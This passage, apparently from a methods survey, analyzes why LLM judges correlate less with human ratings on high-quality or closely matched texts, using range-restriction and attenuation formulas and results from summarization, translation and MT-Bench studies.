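In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, an LLM judge's correlation with human ratings fell on better systems. This has two possible explanations. The judge may be worse at grading good text. For example, it may catch a wrong name but miss that a summary leads with the second most important fact instead of the first. Or it may be just as accurate on good texts, but they differ so little in quality that small errors scramble their order. In the same way, a kitchen scale accurate to within 10 grams will rank melons by weight almost perfectly but eggs rather badly, because eggs differ less in weight.

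The two explanations predict different results for bad texts of similar quality. If high quality lowers the correlation, the judge should agree with human ratings more on these texts than on good texts of similar quality. If the narrow spread lowers it, the correlation should be low in both groups.

### An earlier dispute over automatic metrics

Researchers debated this about automatic metrics before LLM judges existed. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that the standard human ratings for testing metrics came from the 2008 and 2009 TAC summarization competitions, and that newer systems produced better summaries than the ones people had rated. Peyrard had no human ratings for those better summaries, so the paper tested whether five metrics agreed with one another. If two metrics rank good summaries in opposite orders,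 at least one of them must disagree with human judgment.

Peyrard generated summaries of every quality with a search program that kept whichever ones scored highest on a given metric. It produced an average of 1,763 summaries per topic, from random ones to nearly the best possible. The top group contained those that beat LexRank, a standard older summarizer, on at least one metric. The Kendall correlation between two metrics averaged 0.75 over the full range, 0.63 on the competition summaries, and −0.06 in the top group.

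Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment with six metrics. They averaged the scores from all the metrics, divided each document's range of average scores into equal thirds, and calculated the correlations within each third. They used Peyrard's TAC summaries and a new set for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The table gives Kendall correlations between metrics, not between metrics and people.

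| Summaries | Metrics compared | Full range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| TAC | Average of all 15 pairs | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | Average of all 15 pairs | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The metrics agreed with each other much less within any third than over the full range. On the TAC summaries, all 15 pairs of metrics agreed better in the top third than in the bottom third, the opposite of what Peyrard's conclusion suggests. On the news summaries, average agreement was slightly lower in the top third than in the bottom third, but seven of the 15 pairs agreed better in the top third. Bhandari and colleagues concluded that agreement depends on the width of the range rather than its position,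 and recommended comparing bands of equal width.

Peyrard anticipated this objection. The top group covered 38 percent of the scoring range and the competition summaries 35 percent, yet the metrics agreed well on the competition summaries. A narrow range alone therefore can't explain why they agreed less on the top group.

A more likely cause is how Peyrard selected the top group. A summary with a low score on one metric could enter the group only by scoring well on another. This makes metrics look as if they disagree, and it may be why some of the correlations were negative. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) illustrate the effect in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* with invented university applicants whose entrance test scores and school grades are unrelated. Among the 20 percent with the highest totals, the two scores have a correlation of −0.71, because an applicant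 with a poor test result gets in only with a very good grade. Bhandari and colleagues' results have a milder version of the same problem, because they divided summaries into thirds by their average score across the metrics.

Peyrard also compared individual summaries with all the others that beat them on at least one metric. The better the original summary, the smaller the share of these others that beat it on every metric. Bhandari and colleagues objected that this share would naturally fall as the original summary improved, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose scores on five metrics were random and independent, and a summary was at the 10th percentile on every metric. Of the summaries that beat it on at least one metric, 59 percent would beat it on all five. For a summary at the median on every metric, the figure would be 3 percent.

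The dispute gives little reason to think that metrics have particular trouble with good summaries, but neither study could check this against human ratings. The metrics Peyrard tested had Kendall correlations of about 0.4 with human ratings on the competition summaries, but the high-scoring summaries had no human ratings. Peyrard cites a 2013 study by Rankel and colleagues in which ROUGE's correlation with human ratings fell when only the best systems were included. Either high quality or a narrow spread could explain that drop, because the best systems are also closer together in quality.

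### How a narrow spread lowers a correlation

Much of the research on range restriction, the fall in a correlation when cases differ little, concerns selection tests. A university that wants to know how well its entrance test predicts grades has grades only for the students it admitted, who all did well on the test. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula for estimating the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among admitted students. Rearranged to go in the other direction, it is

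$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

The correlation between an LLM judge's scores and human scores is $r$ over all texts and $r'$ within a narrower group. The ratio $u$ is the standard deviation of the human scores in that group divided by their standard deviation over all texts.

Suppose the correlation $r$ between a judge's scores and human scores is 0.6. Human scores then account for 0.36 of the variance in the judge's scores (the square of the correlation), and the other 0.64 is error. Now take a group of texts whose human scores have 0.3 times the standard deviation. If the judge scores these texts the same way, the error is still 0.64, but the variance that follows the human scores shrinks to 0.36 × 0.3², or about 0.032. Human scores now account for 0.032 out of 0.672, or about 5 percent of the variance, and the correlation falls to the square root of that, about 0.22.

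| Spread of human scores compared with all texts ($u$) | Judge with $r$ = 0.6 | Judge with $r$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.22 still accurately describes how well the judge ranks the texts in that group. Whatever the cause, the judge is little help to someone choosing among them. But the cause matters for working out what went wrong and predicting how the judge will do on a more varied set of good texts.

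The formula relies on three assumptions:

- **A straight line.** One extra point from the human raters goes with the same average increase in the judge's score everywhere on the scale.
- **Equal errors.** The judge's scores are scattered equally widely around that line for good and bad texts.
- **Direct selection.** The human score alone determines which texts are in the group.

Zimmermann and colleagues explain that a group's position on the scale doesn't affect the correlation if the errors are equal. A narrow group of terrible summaries would have the same low correlation as an equally narrow group of excellent ones. This suggests a more direct test than comparing correlations. If range restriction is the whole explanation, the judge's scores should fall as many points from the line on bad texts as on good ones.

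The second assumption often fails near the top of a rating scale. A judge that gives almost every good summary a 5 can't make large errors in both directions. The third fails whenever researchers group texts by the system that wrote them. In simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues, selecting applicants on two scores at once made the simple correction underestimate the true correlation. The underestimate averaged 0.07 when the university admitted 30 percent of applicants and 0.14 when it admitted 10 percent. The formula applies to Pearson's correlation, so it is only a rough guide to Spearman's and Kendall's.

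A narrow spread lowers agreement among the human raters too. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, which deals with managers' ratings of employees, uses a similar correction for reliability. Rearranged in the same way, it is

$$R'=1-\frac{1-R}{u^2}$$

where $R$ is the reliability over all cases and $R'$ is the reliability in the narrower group. If the average human rating has a reliability of 0.90 over all texts, halving the spread lowers it to 0.60. The highest correlation that a perfect judge could expect falls from 0.95 to 0.77. When people disagree more about good texts, it may therefore be because the texts are similar, and not because good writing is especially hard to assess.

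In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether LLM judges favor their own answers, the judges' ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings on the qualities that human raters agreed about more, such as completeness and helpfulness. The paper concludes that the same qualities are difficult for people and LLMs to judge. But noisier human ratings of the other qualities would lower the correlations even if the LLMs judged all the qualities equally well.

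### A second look at Shen and colleagues' results

If correlations are low on good systems because scores bunch at the top of the scale, they should fall least where scores don't bunch. The next table can be used to check this for BART, Pegasus and T5, the three systems with the highest overall human ratings. It gives the range of their average scores from the experts, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both LLMs used the reason-then-score format. The last two columns give the Spearman meta-correlations, which are negative when agreement is lower on better systems.

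| Dimension | Experts | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT's meta-correlation | GPT-4's meta-correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.00–4.18 | 3.00–3.54 | 4.88–4.92 | −0.04 | −0.53 |
| Consistency | 4.91–4.94 | 4.74–4.84 | 4.94–4.97 | −0.81 | −0.60 |
| Fluency | 4.88–4.93 | 3.08–3.57 | 4.76–4.94 | −0.75 | −0.84 |
| Relevance | 4.23–4.26 | 4.10–4.41 | 4.95–4.97 | −0.56 | −0.96 |

The results mostly fit this explanation. For coherence, ChatGPT's scores and the experts' scores both have room to vary, and this is the only case with a meta-correlation near zero. In the six cases where the experts' averages, the judge's averages or both are close to 5, the meta-correlation is −0.53 or lower. ChatGPT's result for relevance fits less well, because neither set of averages is close to 5 and the meta-correlation is −0.56. With only 12 systems, however, a value that far from zero could be due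 to chance.

The experts gave the best systems' summaries similar scores for consistency and fluency. Shen and colleagues did not publish the spread of each system's human scores, which the formula needs, but the averages allow a rough estimate. BART's average for consistency is 4.94. If six of its 100 summaries each lost one point, the standard deviation would be 0.24. The differences between the 12 systems' averages alone give the whole dataset a standard deviation of at least 0.58, so $u$ would be 0.41 or less. ChatGPT's Pearson correlation with the experts on consistency is 0.53 over all summaries, and the formula would lower it to 0.25 or less for BART. The actual correlation for BART is −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.20. Range restriction could therefore account for most of the fall in correlation, and possibly all.

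A narrow spread does not have to produce a low correlation. GPT-4 graded the same summaries as ChatGPT, so the human scores were bunched just as tightly. By the same calculation, its overall Pearson correlation of 0.62 should have dropped to 0.31 or less on BART's summaries. Instead it was 0.61, and on T5's summaries it was 0.75, probably because GPT-4 caught some of the few serious errors. Its scores were therefore much more accurate on these two systems than the formula assumes. ChatGPT's correlation on T5's summaries was −0.06, so it did miss something on these systems that a better judge could find. On Pegasus's summaries, ChatGPT had the higher correlation, at 0.305 compared with 0.168 for GPT-4. When so few summaries have errors, one or two of them can determine which judge has the higher correlation.

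GPT-4's own relevance scores cluster near the top of the scale, so its low correlations on relevance are not just a statistical artifact. The problem may still be how GPT-4 used the scale rather than an inability to recognize differences between these summaries, since it might detect them with a finer scale or a direct comparison.

GPT-4's coherence scores bunch in the same way. On BART's summaries, which the experts scored 4.18 on average, GPT-4's correlation with the experts was only 0.03, while ChatGPT's was 0.22. Across the 12 systems, GPT-4's agreement with the experts on coherence was lower where average scores were higher, and this relationship was stronger for GPT-4's own averages (a Spearman correlation of −0.70) than for the experts' (−0.53). The difference is too small to be conclusive with 12 systems, but it fits the explanation that GPT-4's generous scoring lowered its agreement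 more than the quality of the text did.

A ceiling effect doesn't explain BARTScore's meta-correlation of −0.92 on coherence, because the human scores have room to vary and BARTScore's long decimal scores don't pile up at a maximum. Summaries from good systems may have differed less in coherence than summaries from weak systems. If they didn't, BARTScore really was worse at judging the coherence of better summaries. Researchers could find out by calculating the spread of SummEval's public coherence ratings for each system.

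### Grouping texts by the ratings used to test the judge

Sorting texts into bands by their human ratings gives even a perfect judge a low correlation within each band, because the ratings contain errors. Calculating the correlation in each band is therefore a poor way to check whether judges do worse on good text.

Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.64 and a judge's scores equal the true quality of every text. The judge's correlation with the ratings is then 0.80 over all texts. In a band where the ratings are 0.3 times as spread out as they are overall, the formula gives a correlation of 0.37, even though the judge makes no errors.

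The true quality of the texts in this band is about 0.65 times as spread out as it is over the whole set, but most of this variation is missing from their ratings because the raters happened to underrate some better texts and overrate some worse ones. If a second panel with the same reliability rated the same texts, the judge's correlation with the new ratings would be about 0.65. Using one set of ratings to form the bands and another to test the judge therefore removes much of the distortion.

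Sorting texts by noisy ratings also creates a false impression of bias. Texts with very high ratings tend to be good, but rating error has usually raised their scores too. With a reliability of 0.64, texts rated one standard deviation above average are, on average, only 0.64 standard deviations above it. A perfect judge would score them lower than the raters did and seem harsh on good text. For the same reason, it would seem lenient on bad text.

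Shen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by grouping summaries by the system that wrote them. This grouping doesn't depend on ratings, and the errors in 100 ratings mostly cancel out in a system's average.

Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing a more varied set of texts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares LLMs' answers to personality questionnaires with how they behave. Human raters scored 300 samples of behavior drawn from the low, middle and high thirds of the LLM judges' scores. The researchers chose the samples this way to widen the range, and they caution that the agreement figures apply only to those samples. For guardedness, the correlation between the 25 models' average human and judge scores was 0.78 on the 300 samples. It was 0.63 when the judges' averages came from all 2,500 samples, though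 part of that difference is probably because people and judges were then scoring different sets of texts.

### Translations without major errors

Translation is a better test because several metrics and an LLM judge have graded the same good and bad translations. In the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the WMT translation competition, human annotators marked no errors in between 19 and 63 percent of translations, depending on the language pair and type of text. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested how well automatic scores rank translations that have no major errors.

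Agrawal and colleagues' main results are for English-to-German translations from 2023. A translation lost 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, as in the study by Freitag and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues counted a translation as high quality if it lost fewer than 5 points. They calculated Spearman correlations in three ways: across all translations, among translations of the same source text, and among translations of the same source text when all of them were high quality. Fewer source texts met the last condition, so they drew random samples of the same size for the other two.

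| Metric or judge | All translations pooled | Same source, all translations | Same source, high-quality translations | Share of the correlation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 | 80% |
| MaTESe | 0.593 | 0.341 | 0.254 | 74% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 68% |
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 | 67% |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 | 44% |
| BERTScore | 0.367 | 0.325 | 0.134 | 41% |
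| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 | 48% |

The last column compares the two columns before it. GEMBA-MQM is an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 to find errors in a translation. The others are automatic metrics. COMET and the related xCOMET were trained to predict human scores, while BLEU counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation.

Every correlation fell on the high-quality translations. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that range restriction is the cause, because the human scores lie between −5 and 0 and often tie. But GEMBA-MQM's correlation fell from 0.462 to 0.368, while COMET's fell from 0.461 to 0.202. Both were graded against the same human scores, so a narrower spread should have lowered them by about the same amount. The spread would have to shrink to 40 percent of its original size to produce COMET's fall, but only to 76 percent to produce GEMBA-MQM's.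 The range restriction formula is only approximate for averages of Spearman correlations, but a gap this large suggests that COMET was worse than GEMBA-MQM at ranking good translations in particular.

GEMBA-MQM may have kept more of its correlation than the other metrics in the table because it looks for errors, as the annotators did. It can give two flawless translations the same score, while COMET usually gives them slightly different scores, and the difference is meaningless. MaTESe, which also looks for errors, kept the second-largest share of its correlation. However, if Agrawal and colleagues left out sources for which ties made the correlation undefined, GEMBA-MQM's average would cover fewer sources than COMET's, and perhaps easier ones.

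The high-quality group also has the problem described above, because the same human scores were used to select its translations and to measure how well each metric ranked them. This probably makes all the figures in that column too low, but is less likely to explain why COMET fell so much further than GEMBA-MQM.

Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether each metric gave full or nearly full marks to translations in which annotators had found no errors, a test that doesn't depend on ranking similar translations. Nine of the 15 metrics typically did not. GEMBA-MQM had the best F1 score, which combines the share of flawless translations that got full marks with the share of full marks that went to flawless translations. But it frequently gave full marks to translations by GPT-4, the model it runs on, in which annotators had found errors. These mistakes are errors in the scores themselves,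 so range restriction can't explain them, and they matter more as a larger share of translations approaches full marks.

### Ceiling effects in studies from 2026

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) report the spread of human scores, so the formula can be applied directly. They had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 passages by the second-century Greek physician Galen. Ten came from a work of medical theory and ten from a book of drug recipes. Specialists marked the errors in all 60 translations and agreed on a score for each, with 100 meaning no errors.

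| | Medical theory | Drug recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Standard deviation | 4.8 | 26.2 |
| BERTScore's correlation with human scores | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| COMET's correlation with human scores | −0.07 | 0.62 |

The large spread on the recipes comes mainly from two passages full of rare ingredients, where one translation scored 0. The metrics could distinguish these failures from competent translations, but on the theoretical work, none of the seven metrics Zainaldin and colleagues tried correlated significantly with human scores. They concluded that automatic metrics can't measure differences in quality among good translations.

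Range restriction alone predicts nearly the same result, even if the metrics are no worse at judging good text. The standard deviation for the theoretical work is 0.18 times that for the recipes, so the formula would lower COMET's correlation from 0.62 to 0.14 and BERTScore's from 0.85 to 0.28. With 30 translations, the margin of error is more than 0.3, so COMET's actual correlation of −0.07 is consistent with the prediction, while BERTScore's −0.10 is just outside the margin. The two works differ in more than translation quality, and both metrics are automatic metrics rather than LLM judges, which Zainaldin and colleagues left for a separate study.

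In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), sixteen managers and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used a 1-to-5 scale to rate an LLM's advice on ten business decisions.

| Quality | Average human score | Average judge score | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 4.45 | 3.30 | 0.92 |
| Keeping to the constraints | 4.66 | 3.20 | 0.90 |
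| Agreement with the advice | 4.59 | 3.50 | 0.70 |
| Actionability | 4.61 | 4.10 | 0.53 |

Ozturk Birim and colleagues attribute the low correlation on actionability to human and judge scores that were both near the maximum. But the human average was even higher for keeping to the constraints, where the correlation was 0.90. The judge's average was highest on actionability, so a narrow spread in the judge's scores is a more plausible cause, as with GPT-4 on relevance. With only ten cases, the 95 percent interval for the actionability correlation is about −0.15 to 0.87, so chance could explain much of the difference between the two correlations.

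The high correlation on constraints also shows that people's ratings can still reveal the order of the texts when the average is high. The average correlation between two managers was only 0.16, but averaging 16 people's ratings raises the reliability to roughly 0.75 and can reveal small, consistent differences between texts that all score above 4. Three raters who nearly always give a 5, as on SummEval's consistency scale, provide much less information.

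Scores can also bunch at the bottom of the scale. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) tested LLMs on questions from Japan's national school assessment, and both GPT-4o and two people graded the LLMs' written answers. On the Japanese-language questions, the correlation between GPT-4o's accuracy figures and the human ones was close to zero. The paper gives the narrow range of low scores as one likely reason, since people had marked only about a quarter of the answers correct. High quality can't explain the low correlation when most answers were wrong, but the result is weak evidence because there were only four written questions.

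## Choosing between two texts of similar quality

Choosing between two texts is hard when they are close in quality, whether both are good or both are bad. People may struggle to choose between a summary with five false statements and one with six, and they may struggle just as much with two excellent summaries that differ in one minor detail. But almost anyone can choose between one of the bad summaries and one of the excellent ones. The effect of a small quality gap is easy to mistake for an effect of high quality because the best systems are often close to each other in quality.

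### How often equally accurate raters agree

Suppose a person and an LLM judge compare the same two texts. Each perceives a text's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and prefers the text that seems better. All the errors are independent. If the texts differ in true quality by $g$, the probability that either rater picks the better one is

$$p=\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

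where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because a comparison includes the errors on both texts. The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

The judge and the person are equally accurate at each quality gap. With a gap of 3, each picks the better text 98 percent of the time, and they agree 97 percent of the time. With a gap of 0.5, each picks the better text 64 percent of the time, and they agree 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

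The next table gives the expected agreement with one human rater for three judges.

| Quality gap | Judge with no errors | Judge as accurate as the person | Judge with errors twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 54% | 52% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% | 57% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% | 72% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 84% |

Even a perfect judge would disagree with the human rater on more than a third of the pairs closest in quality. It is also hard to tell from these pairs which judge is better. Doubling a judge's errors lowers its agreement with the rater from 97 to 84 percent when the quality gap is 3, but only from 54 to 52 percent when the gap is 0.5. Telling the original judge from the one with doubled errors would take thousands of pairs at the smaller gap, but only about 50 at the larger one.

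These formulas don't include the quality level. A gap of 0.5 is as hard to see between two terrible texts as between two excellent ones if the errors are the same size. If judges make larger errors on good texts, they should agree with people less on pairs of good texts than on pairs of bad texts with the same gap. Most studies have varied the gap without holding the quality level fixed, so they can't test this.

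### MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and older metrics

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench from 80 two-part questions. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed, the pair counted as a tie.

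On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 matched a human vote 85 percent of the time, and two people matched each other 81 percent of the time. These figures leave out ties, which reduces the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person from 1,343 to 859 and probably removes many of the closest pairs. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 87 percent of the time without ties and 64 percent with them.

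Zheng and colleagues then calculated agreement separately for each pair of chatbots, again excluding ties. It rose from 70 percent for chatbots with similar win rates to nearly 100 percent for those with very different ones. Many of the disagreements were also mild. When people who had voted differently from GPT-4 saw its explanation, they called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent, although a fluent explanation may have persuaded some of them.

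The stronger of two chatbots can still give the worse answer to a particular question. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), LLM judges compared pairs of math solutions, one right and one wrong. The judges were more accurate when the right solution came from the stronger model, and the difference in ability between the two models explained over 78 percent of the variation in accuracy. The judges apparently favored the stronger model's answers whether or not they were right. The same preference may explain some of the high agreement between judges and humans on chatbots of unequal ability, since a judge that favors the stronger chatbot will usually match the human vote.

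Automatic metrics also do worse on close pairs, as ChatGPT did on the 11 closest pairs of systems in Shen and colleagues' study. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) used Kendall's tau to compare metrics' rankings of summarization systems with human rankings.

| Metric | Dataset | Pairs of systems | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
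|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | SummEval | Closest 20% by BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1 | SummEval | Less than 0.5 points apart | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1 | RealSumm | Less than 0.5 points apart | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Recent papers had reported an average improvement of half a ROUGE-1 point for new systems on CNN and Daily Mail articles. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered only about 54 percent of such pairs the same way people did.

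However, Deutsch, Dror and Roth defined close pairs by the metric's own scores, so people may have seen a clear difference between the systems in some pairs. The results show that a small difference in ROUGE means little, but they don't establish that ROUGE fails on systems of similar quality. The closest fifth of SummEval's pairs contains only 24 pairs, and the human rankings were not fully stable. Rankings based on two random samples of articles had a tau of about 0.80 to 0.85 with each other.

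### Newer judges on close pairs

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) used human ratings to measure the gap between individual texts. They took 200 school reading passages from the CLEAR dataset and 200 student essays from the ASAP 2.0 dataset. Teachers had compared the passages in pairs and judged which was easier to understand, and people had scored the essays from 1 to 6. Six small LLMs compared the texts in pairs, in both orders. The table shows how often each judge chose the same text both times, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap and the quarter with the largest. It also gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's final ranking and the human ranking.

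| Judge | Passages, closest pairs | Passages, farthest pairs | Passages, ranking | Essays, closest pairs | Essays, farthest pairs | Essays, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 | 74% | 85% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 | 62% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 | 65% | 94% | 0.73 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 | 77% | 94% | 0.69 |
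| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 | 19% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 | 78% | 95% | 0.74 |

Every judge was less consistent on the pairs closest in quality. Gemma-3-4B was the least consistent, choosing the same passage both times in only 9 percent of these pairs. It still ranked the passages about as accurately as the far more consistent GPT-5.4-nano, because it got enough of the pairs with larger quality differences right to put the passages in roughly the right order.

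Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking. Each text has a strength, $\theta$, and the probability that text $i$ beats text $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

When two texts differ in strength by 0.5, the odds that the stronger one wins are about 1.6 to 1, so a win for the weaker text is unremarkable. When they differ by 3, the odds are 20 to 1, and a win for the weaker text strongly suggests that the judge made a mistake. Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that all matched human choices 60 percent of the time but made their mistakes on different pairs. The judges that made more mistakes on pairs far apart in strength produced much worse rankings.

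The results for real judges fit this account. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the farthest pairs and 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. The weaker correlation could easily be due to chance. A team ranking texts of widely varying quality can therefore tolerate a lot of inconsistency on close pairs. But a team choosing between two leading systems has only close pairs, and Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

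Brocai and Becker also point out that uniformly weak answers differ as little in quality as uniformly strong ones. Harder questions therefore test judges better only if the answers to them vary more in quality.

The strongest current models may be more consistent than these six small ones, but Brocai and Becker report that top models failed on about a quarter of difficult cases in SAGE, a 2025 benchmark. SAGE checks whether a judge contradicts itself and uses no human labels, so it doesn't measure disagreement with people.

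Whether a judge compares two answers directly or scores them separately also affects how well it chooses between them. In Landesberg's study, the judge achieved 61 percent of the possible improvement over a random choice with direct comparison, but only 21 percent with separate scores. It could apparently detect many differences that its separate scores did not show.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and an LLM judge chose between pairs of arguments, and the judge agreed with people more when the gap in quality was large. Across all pairs, the judge's choices had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of people preferring each argument, compared with 0.66 on pairs with large gaps. The paper still describes the judge as equally reliable on close and distant pairs, based on a measure that stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 for every size of gap. That measure compares the judge with human raters,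 who were also less consistent on close pairs. The model of two equally accurate raters predicts these results, although the judge's own earlier comparisons defined the gaps.

### Human disagreement as a limit

If people disagree about a pair, no judge can match all of them, just as no judge could have matched all three readers who split over GPT-3's summaries. For correlations, the standard formula for this limit is

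$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_m}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that the human and judge scores would have without random errors, and $R_h$ and $R_m$ are the reliabilities of the human and judge scores. Statisticians call the loss attenuation. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts:

$$R=\frac{V_{\text{quality}}}{V_{\text{quality}}+V_{\text{error}}}$$

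Suppose again that people and the judge make errors with a standard deviation of 1, and that both measure the same quality, so $r_{\text{true}}$ is 1. If the texts' true quality has a standard deviation of 2, both reliabilities are 4/5, or 0.8, so the observed correlation is also 0.8. If the standard deviation is 0.5, both reliabilities are 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and so is the observed correlation. The errors are the same size in both cases, but they make up most of the variation when the texts are similar in quality.

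Averaging ratings from more people raises the limit on how often a judge can agree with them. In the pairwise model with a gap of 0.5, a perfect judge would agree with one person 64 percent of the time and with the average of nine people 86 percent of the time. A judge only as accurate as one person would agree with the nine-person average only 60 percent of the time, because averaging the human ratings doesn't reduce the judge's own errors.

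LLM judges also make random errors. *Rating Roulette* ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench comparisons with identical instructions. The alphas in the table measure agreement beyond chance.

| Judge | Alpha with its own repeated verdicts | Alpha with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61 percent of comparisons. The human raters' alpha with one another was 0.48. If we treat the alphas as reliabilities, the attenuation formula gives about 0.52 as the highest agreement Qwen 3 could reach with a person, given the random error on both sides. Its actual agreement was 0.43, not far below that limit. This estimate is rough because alpha is not quite a correlation.

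Taking the majority verdict of several runs removes some of a judge's random error. On SummaC, a test of detecting unfaithful summaries, the majority verdict raised the three judges' accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points over a single run. Turning off the randomness in the judges' output did not help. Repeated runs can't reveal errors that a judge makes every time, so a reliability estimate based on them is too high when used in the attenuation formula.

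Disagreement among human raters doesn't explain every mismatch between LLM and human ratings. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) grouped SummEval summaries by how well the three experts agreed about them. The table gives alphas for coherence. Each LLM judge's alpha measures its agreement with the experts' median score.

| Summaries | Experts with one another | GPT-4 | Mistral Large | Claude 3 Sonnet |
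|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three experts gave the same score (12%) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| All three gave different scores (21%) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

On the disputed summaries, GPT-4 and Mistral Large seem to agree with the experts more than the experts agree with one another. On the undisputed ones, all three judges agree with the experts far less than the experts agree with one another, and disagreement between the experts can't be the reason. One cause is how the judges use the scale. For example, Mistral Large almost never gave a 5 for coherence, although the experts' median score was 5 for over 24 percent of the summaries.

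The judges' apparent advantage on disputed texts is misleading. Selecting texts on which the experts disagreed makes the experts look inconsistent, as it did with the raters of code summaries. In a simulation by Elangovan et al., even random labels seemed to match people better than people matched one another when enough of the texts were disputed. He et al. avoid this problem by dividing six raters into two groups of three, then using one group's ratings to find the disputed texts and the other group's to test the judge.

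A similar problem affects the 81 percent agreement between people on MT-Bench. Suppose three people vote for A, A and B. Two of them picked at random agree a third of the time, but a judge that votes for A matches a randomly picked person two thirds of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared individuals with the majority vote as well. On the first part of each question, people matched the majority 90 percent of the time and GPT-4 matched it 85 percent of the time, which reverses GPT-4's apparent lead. However, the human figure is inflated because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

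Elangovan and colleagues suggest that when two chatbots are close in ability, divided human votes may only mean that their answers are alike. Their MT-Bench results allow a small test of whether LLM judges do worse when people are divided. Across three pairs of chatbots, GPT-4 matched the human majority in 40 of 51 comparisons (78 percent) when people were unanimous and in 39 of 59 (66 percent) when they were clearly divided. The difference could be due to chance, and Claude and GPT-3.5 matched the majority more often when people were divided.

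People and LLMs also find different texts hard to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates how hard each summary was to judge for each group. The LLMs had more hard cases than people did for consistency (75 percent versus 51 percent) but fewer for coherence (35 percent versus 57 percent). An LLM judge may therefore fail on a pair that people find easy, for reasons other than a small gap in quality.

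### What decides a close comparison

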